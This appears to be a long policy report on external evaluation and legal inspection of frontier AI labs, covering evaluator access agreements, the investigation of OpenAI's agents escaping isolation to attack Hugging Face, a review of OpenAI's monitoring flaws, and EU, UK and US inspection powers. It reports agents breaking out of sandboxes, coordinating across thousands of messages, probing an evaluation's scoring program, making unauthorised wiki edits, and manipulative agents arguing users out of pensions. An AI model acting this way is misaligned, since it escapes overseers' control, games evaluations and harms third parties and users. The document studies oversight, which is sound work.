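| Funding and other ties | METR takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations | Accenture is a business partner of Anthropic | Earlier joint research with OpenAI; payment unclear | METR takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it; Anthropic is an investor |

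The agreements differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. At OpenAI, Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with people on an approved list. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who isn't on the list therefore cannot tell Apollo about a problem in confidence.

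Apollo also cannot publish an employee's statement on the employee's word alone. If an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the statement is true. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, according to its announcement, which thezvi quotes.

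Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not tell the public if it found one behaving dangerously. The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was one of these models.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can also go to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. A report from people who do not work for the company's leaders could be very useful to the committee. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

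None of the six agreements would obviously expose the pension trial. At Anthropic, the researcher could probably describe it to METR, whose staff might then ask for the agents' instructions. But METR could not read the man's conversations, which are the best evidence of what the agents did to him, if Anthropic treated them as customer data. At OpenAI, Apollo might miss the trial because it checks whether models work against their developers, and these agents did exactly what their developers wanted.

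### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's November announcement referred to the company's commitments under the White House accord but did not mention Altman's promise.

The pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thought interviews mattered because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. thezvi says that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

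In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to a company's code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's pilot was narrower than this proposal. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing what it will cover.

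Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said he had seen outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access in his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

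This is a reasonable defence of starting small, because six newcomers with unrestricted access could leak a great deal before anyone discovered which safeguards worked. It does less to justify calling the access employee-like, or letting people believe it would be. There was also no common standard a month earlier, when Anthropic reached its agreement with METR.

In early December, weeks into the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

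Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. In Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he said that the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

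The two accounts may be compatible. A company could give evaluators an enormous amount of data about one stage of one model's training, and they could still be unable to answer the question it had asked them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
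- Strong tests did not reveal a tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- The developers would detect such reasoning if it occurred.

Records from one stage of training might show that this stage rewarded subversion, but they could not show that no other stage did, or that the model behaved well once employees began using it. Finding a single attempt at subversion would disprove the last claim, but Apollo would need to know about all internal use to confirm it.

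Anthropic searched its 141,006 evaluation runs and found three breaches. If each breach happened in a single run, an outside evaluator who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. For a 50% chance, the evaluator would have needed to read about 29,000 runs. The company's monitors can narrow the search, but then the evaluator depends on the monitors having detected the problem.

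Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report might be more useful than a reassuring one based on the same evidence, as long as Apollo explained exactly what it could not see.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

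METR published the results in August. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Three people could not read all this in six days, as each would have had to get through almost 3,900 messages and files a day, or eight a minute for eight hours. The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports often lacked key details, contained mistakes or sounded too confident.

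This weakens some of the findings more than others. A person can check a count of agents or messages against the logs with a simple program. A claim about what hundreds of agents were trying to achieve depends on interpreting a lot of text, and the investigators could check only some of those interpretations themselves. A human could read a message that an AI analyst had wrongly flagged and correct the mistake, but probably nobody read any important messages the analyst overlooked.

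Even so, the public learned far more about the agents' behaviour than Hugging Face could have discovered from its own systems, and did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. Only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had written to one another before the intrusion, and METR could not have read them without an invitation.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

On 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents were probably responsible, METR and Redwood began a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Each sent one researcher, and the review lasted until 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices, which stayed in the building.

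METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in the system. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expected greater transparency next time.

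Two researchers found these flaws in three weeks, which suggests that OpenAI had much to gain from giving them access. The public gained less. Readers of the summary learned in October that the system had been flawed in July. They had to take OpenAI's word that it had repaired the flaws, and they could not tell how much the summary left out.

### METR's judgements of Anthropic and the industry

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 it agreed with a pilot report's conclusion that the risk of serious sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low, although it disagreed with parts of the argument. In May 2026 it judged that one of the company's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been correct.

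METR's judgement was awkward for Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator is known to have at a leading AI company, so in this case at least, criticism did not keep the evaluator out.

But METR has acknowledged that its wish to keep good relations with the companies shaped its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published in May 2026. An evaluator that offends a company today may get less access next year, and without access it has little to report. It can protect the relationship without lying, by choosing a gentler phrase or leaving an awkward question until the next assessment.

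Readers cannot easily correct for this, because they don't know what METR would have written otherwise, but they at least know about it because METR admitted it. A consultancy equally worried about losing a client would probably not have published such an admission.

### Who should control what evaluators publish

According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies worry that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take what they learn to a competitor. The companies also have to keep attackers from learning how their safeguards work.

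Security is the companies' best argument for some control over publication. If METR had published every flaw in OpenAI's monitoring before OpenAI could fix it, people looking for a way past the monitoring would have been among the readers. Software researchers have long dealt with this problem by telling the company first and publishing later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end, because most of the case for secrecy disappears once someone has verified the fix.

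Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new technique reportedly made OpenAI's Astra more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Competitors would like to know how the technique works, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the model writes its plans down in order to judge whether monitors can detect a dangerous one.

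Even Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architecture, the category most likely to contain such a technique. METR can still test whether monitoring works, but it may have to judge the results without knowing what caused them. It would be safer to let a few evaluators see the relevant parts of the design and publish only how those parts affect oversight. A competitor would learn much less from a statement that a new design hides half of a model's reasoning than from the design itself.

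The concern about staff moving to rivals is also reasonable, since a small group of evaluators may see inside several companies in a year. But AI companies' own researchers change employers too, and California law generally prevents contracts that would stop them. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors address the problem directly, with conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A right to edit an evaluator's report doesn't stop the evaluator from taking what they learned to a rival.

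The evaluators argue that outsiders can trust a report only if the company could not have changed its conclusions. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Contract excerpts it published defined the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor might have needed permission to tell readers what it had been barred from saying. The terms Transluce and Apollo have published are much better in this respect because they let both organizations tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work.

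That right matters more than the exact length of the list of permitted redactions. If METR writes that Anthropic removed two paragraphs about architecture that don't affect METR's conclusion, readers lose little. If METR says it disagrees with a redaction, journalists and legislators know what to ask about. Under the terms of the summer's monitoring review, they might not have known anything was missing.

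Besides controlling publication, a company can influence evaluators by choosing and paying them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors or subsidise their use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, for instance by not holding its shares or receiving funding from it.

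Faculty does not obviously meet this condition. Its owner, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude and to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. Faculty's researchers may be willing to criticise Claude, but their parent company makes money when its clients trust the model.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to the work of a contractor than of an independent assessor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro noted, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

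There is good evidence from another industry that these arrangements affect what auditors report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

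AI companies could adopt parts of the same solution, although a pollution reading is easier to check than a judgement about a model's intentions, and METR's staff are not like auditors who made up numbers for a fee. The companies could pay into a common fund, let an independent body assign the evaluators, and allow a second team to repeat some of the work. This would be difficult at first because few organisations have the necessary skills. Companies would also have to accept evaluators they had not chosen.

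Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR's staff work in the company's offices and use its systems, as bank inspectors do, but Anthropic can ask them to leave, which a bank cannot do with its inspectors.

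## Inspection that a company cannot refuse

A bank cannot turn its inspectors away, because the law gives them the right to be there. No AI law in Europe, Britain or the United States yet gives officials the same right to inspect a company's training runs. Officials have some weaker powers, and a few laws written for other purposes would let them into an AI company's building.

A company with a duty to report tells an authority about certain events or risks in its own words. If it must also hire an auditor, an outsider checks its account, though the company may choose and pay the auditor. Officials who can demand documents may get records the company would never have volunteered, but they need some idea of what to ask for. If they can test a model, they can see for themselves what it does. Officials who can enter premises can examine machines and files before anyone has time to alter or remove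 them.

The table lists the main laws from the weakest kind of power to the strongest. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. An operation is a single calculation during training.

| Kind of power | Law | Applies from | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
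| Duty to report | California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duty to report | New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of similar models |
| Duty to hire an auditor | Illinois's SB 315 | January 2028 | Developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million |
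| Power to demand documents | EU AI Act, Article 91 | August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Power to test a model | EU AI Act, Article 92 | August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Power to enter premises | EU competition law | May 2004 | Any business, in a competition investigation |
| Power to enter premises | EU data protection law | May 2018 | Any organisation whose use of personal data the law covers |

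The maximum fines vary widely. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

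### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

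Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, officials evaluating a model may ask for its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may inspect and change the model's state while they use it. They can ask for every level of access the provider gives its own employees, and more if they need it. Anthropic gave METR nearly this much access by agreement, but a company that refuses the Commission can be fined under Article 101.

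The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the officials do, which helps keep their test questions secret. It can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could count against many of the people who know these companies' systems best.

None of this includes a right to enter or search a building. Article 92 requires the company to provide access to a model. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

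In competition cases, by contrast, Commission officials can arrive unannounced, enter offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms overnight. A company that refuses an inspection the Commission has formally ordered risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal. If the AI Office had the same power, it could compare an AI company's written answers with the logs on its machines on the day of the inspection. It could do this only inside the EU, and would need another government's help to enter a data centre in Texas.

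Other European officials can already enter some premises. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data protection authorities access to buildings and equipment where a company processes personal data, subject to national procedure. The AI Act's original text gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over systems that a company builds on its own model. Under EU product law, those powers can include entering business premises. An official might therefore be able to enter an office to check a chatbot but not the model it runs on.

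### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

Article 2 excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape does not easily fit this definition. The Act could therefore cover a company that deliberately tries a system out on the public but not one that lets its agents escape by mistake. A court would probably try to avoid this odd result, but to do so it would have to read the exclusion narrowly.

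The Commission says there is no gap in the AI Act. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reported Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, disagree and argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

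The Commission's reading is persuasive for a model that a company sells, or is about to sell, in Europe, because the company could hardly manage the model's risks without looking at its training. It is less persuasive for the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models used only internally, but no EU court has yet ruled on any of them.

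The Code of Practice avoids some of this uncertainty because the companies that sign it accept duties during development. They agree to assess a model's risks at points they set in advance and to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. They must also track, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so the deadline would have been 25 July at the latest.

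Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set was about safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

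The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a report that *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to Euronews. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this an investigation into both companies. The Commission has confirmed sending requests to providers of the most advanced models but has not named those providers. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

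Requests like these are useful only if officials know that something has happened. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. He thinks the Act required this report but may not require companies to report similar incidents in the future.

OpenAI filed no formal report about a May incident in which its models escaped from a test and reached RubyGems, a public library of software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A company that is unsure has an obvious reason to call an incident minor.

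OpenAI did send a report about another case. Four outside researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used a German wiki for software developers without permission between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). The Commission did not confirm OpenAI's report until the case had become public, and it did not reveal when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the duty to report or the publicity prompted it.

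By the start of December, the Commission was not publicly known to have ordered access to a model under Article 92 or fined a model's provider. This isn't surprising after four months, since a company has at least 21 days just to answer preliminary findings before a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner and temporarily keep a model off the European market, but that would not necessarily stop a company from training it elsewhere.

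### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no legal power to demand a model, a document or an interview. It also cannot enter a company's premises or block a release. Companies give it access by agreement, as they do with METR.

The institute has still had better access than the EU at times. By May 2026, before the AI Office could compel companies to cooperate, the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model while the Commission was still talking to the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The EU took months to test the model, a delay that The New Indian Express connects with US export control orders. A company may cooperate readily with officials it trusts, and legal powers do not guarantee quick access to a model that another government controls. But the institute depends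 on the companies' goodwill and would have no recourse if one refused after an embarrassing incident.

Britain's data protection regulator has stronger powers over a narrower subject. It can order a company to let officials onto its premises to check how it handles personal data, and the regulator can also apply for a search warrant. These powers would help the regulator investigate a secret experiment on users, but would hardly help it investigate a hacking test that involved no personal data.

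### Reports and audits in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. SB 53 is one of the few laws that expressly require information about internal deployment, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary.

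Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger this duty. Critical safety incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to provoke deception, so the state could perhaps have argued that the breach qualified. The duty should clearly cover an attack by several hundred agents on another company.

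New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which inspects banks. But the Act relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, so the new office will not automatically be able to examine AI companies the way the department examines banks.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must commission an annual independent audit of their compliance and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. These auditors will have a legal basis for their work, unlike the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. But each developer will commission its own auditor, an arrangement that encouraged false reports in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

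Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed the quality of auditors. AB 1405 was designed to make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who volunteered for certification would get some protection in lawsuits, but a company that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

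Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of the leading AI companies. But Congress has not passed a general audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill on advanced AI, is still a proposal.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. He signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No official can fine a company for ignoring the accord, but a company that falsely claimed in public to follow it might be sued for deceiving its customers.

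### When an American inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to inspect an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, and the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner but made such warrants fairly easy to obtain. An inspector can get one without evidence of a crime, either by presenting specific evidence of a violation or by showing that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a schedule based on accident rates.

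The Court has long made an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect frequent government inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars without a warrant. The Court allowed the search and set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without warrants must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also tell owners to expect inspections and limit their time, place and scope, so that it protects owners roughly as well as a warrant would.

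In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that let police demand a hotel's guest records on the spot. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested without a chance to challenge the demand first before a neutral decision-maker. The city argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. The Court said that ordinary licences and hygiene rules did not make them one, and that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards.

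AI development would probably not qualify for the exception today. It has no long history of government inspection, and laws like SB 53 mostly require companies to publish plans and send reports. But a new industry can qualify. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court remarked that it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power never could. In *Patel*, it also gave weight to whether a business poses a clear and significant risk to the public, which is easier to argue for a company whose AI agents attack third parties than for a hotel. If Congress licensed large training runs and set detailed rules for inspecting them, the exception might eventually apply.

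Inspectors could do most of their work without this exception. They can still make surprise visits, because a judge can issue an inspection warrant without telling the company. Officials can also demand documents without a warrant if the company has a chance to object before it faces a penalty. The main obstacle is that Congress has not authorised any agency to inspect AI development. The FDA can inspect drug trials because Congress gave it that power, and the Constitution would allow a similar law for AI.

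### What officials can obtain after harm

General laws already let American officials obtain a company's records once they suspect a violation. At the end of September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC enforces federal competition and consumer-protection law. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. The investigation is confidential, so the public may learn little unless the FTC sues or reaches a settlement.

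California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The lawsuit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety.

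According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents in its tests more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself had reported these cases to the state, and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the figure shows how much SB 53's duty to report can miss, since it did not cover even the Hugging Face breach.

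OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesman pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

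The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count differently. The state is also asking for an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter much more than the money.

If the case continues, it could also give the state something close to an inspection. In a California lawsuit, one side can demand the other's documents, question its employees under oath, and ask to enter its property to examine an operation there. OpenAI could ask the judge to limit these demands and keep its secrets out of the public file. A lawsuit can therefore open more of a company to inspection than the AI Act's rules on models can, but it may take years and usually starts after the damage is done.

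### The pension trial under these laws

In the United States, nobody would have to report the pension trial, because it caused no deaths and the losses are far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The quarterly summaries would omit it for the same reason. An Illinois auditor might read the company's safety policy, confirm that the trial complied with it and investigate no further.

The FTC or a state attorney general could do much more by treating the trial as a possible deception of consumers. Either could demand the agents' instructions, the consent records and the transcripts. But someone, perhaps the researcher, would have to tell them about the trial first.

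In Europe the company would find it harder to claim the exclusion for testing, because it tried the agents on real users of a service already on the market. It might have broken the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since the company built the agents on its own model, the AI Office would probably handle the case. The instructions and transcripts would show what the company had told the agents to do. Testing the model would not help much, because it would show only that the model can argue against pensions, which most chatbots can do if asked.

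The trial also used personal data, including what people had told the chatbot about their money. A data protection authority could therefore demand the records and, if national procedure allowed, search the company's European offices for them. This is the clearest right of entry in the case, and it comes from a 2016 EU law that was not written with persuasive agents in mind.

### Should inspection be compulsory?

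One argument for compulsory inspection is that companies have left things out when they chose what to show. The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. An official with a right to inspect could have asked more. The possibility of inspection also gives a company a reason to keep accurate records, even if inspectors rarely come.

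Critics doubt that officials would understand what they found. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei says this is nowhere near enough. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. These numbers are worrying if officials have to judge whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, but less so for simpler failures, such as the unnoticed internet connection in Anthropic's test environment, which a competent network engineer could have found.

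Leaks are a more serious danger, because a government office that held several companies' weights would attract capable spies. Inspectors can reduce the risk by working on the company's machines and taking no copies. They may also be able to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its test questions and Google's weights were loaded into an encrypted section of a computer. MINT Research notes that this was a small model running on a single chip, that the evaluators could not inspect all the code, and that Google's own services helped verify the system.

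Inspectors may not always need deep access. Goyal and colleagues trained small AI programs to act as auditors and varied how much of a model they could see, how many questions they could ask and how large the auditing program was. When the auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and a larger program helped more than deeper access. But an auditor had to see inside the model to catch a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. These results suggest that officials need deeper access when they have little reason to trust the company, but both tests used small models built for the purpose, so the findings may not apply to the largest models.

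Inspection need not cause much delay. A drug company needs approval before it starts a trial, but inspectors could read an AI company's logs while its work continued and ask for a pause only if they found something dangerous. Slow officials are a bigger problem, because a three-week trial may end before they have drafted a request to inspect it. Inspectors could still find out what happened if the law required companies to keep their instructions, logs and transcripts for a few years.

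Companies might also move out of the EU to avoid inspection. The AI Act makes this less attractive because it covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that moved would also have to give up its European customers to escape the Act.

A single American state is in a weaker position. The L.A. Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The companies have good reasons to stay near their staff and investors, but the state has a strong reason not to risk driving them away. A federal law would remove the incentive to move to another state.

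A company could move a single training run to a country that allows no inspections and keep its headquarters, staff and customers where they are. Officials elsewhere could still demand the company's records, but to check them they would have to find out from a distance what the data centre was doing.

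## What satellite, power and network measurements reveal about a facility

An official who cannot enter a data centre can still photograph it from orbit, ask the utility how much electricity it uses or, with the right access, put a meter on its cables. A satellite image is often enough to show that a large AI facility exists at a given place, and an electricity reading sets a loose limit on how much computation it runs. It is much harder to learn from such measurements what the computation is for.

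Even the best instruments can show only roughly what a facility's computers are being used for. Some can distinguish training from inference, which means running a model to produce answers. But inference includes a chatbot explaining pensions, a chatbot secretly arguing against them, and hundreds of agents attacking another company. To tell these uses apart, someone has to read the models' instructions or messages.

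### Satellite and thermal images

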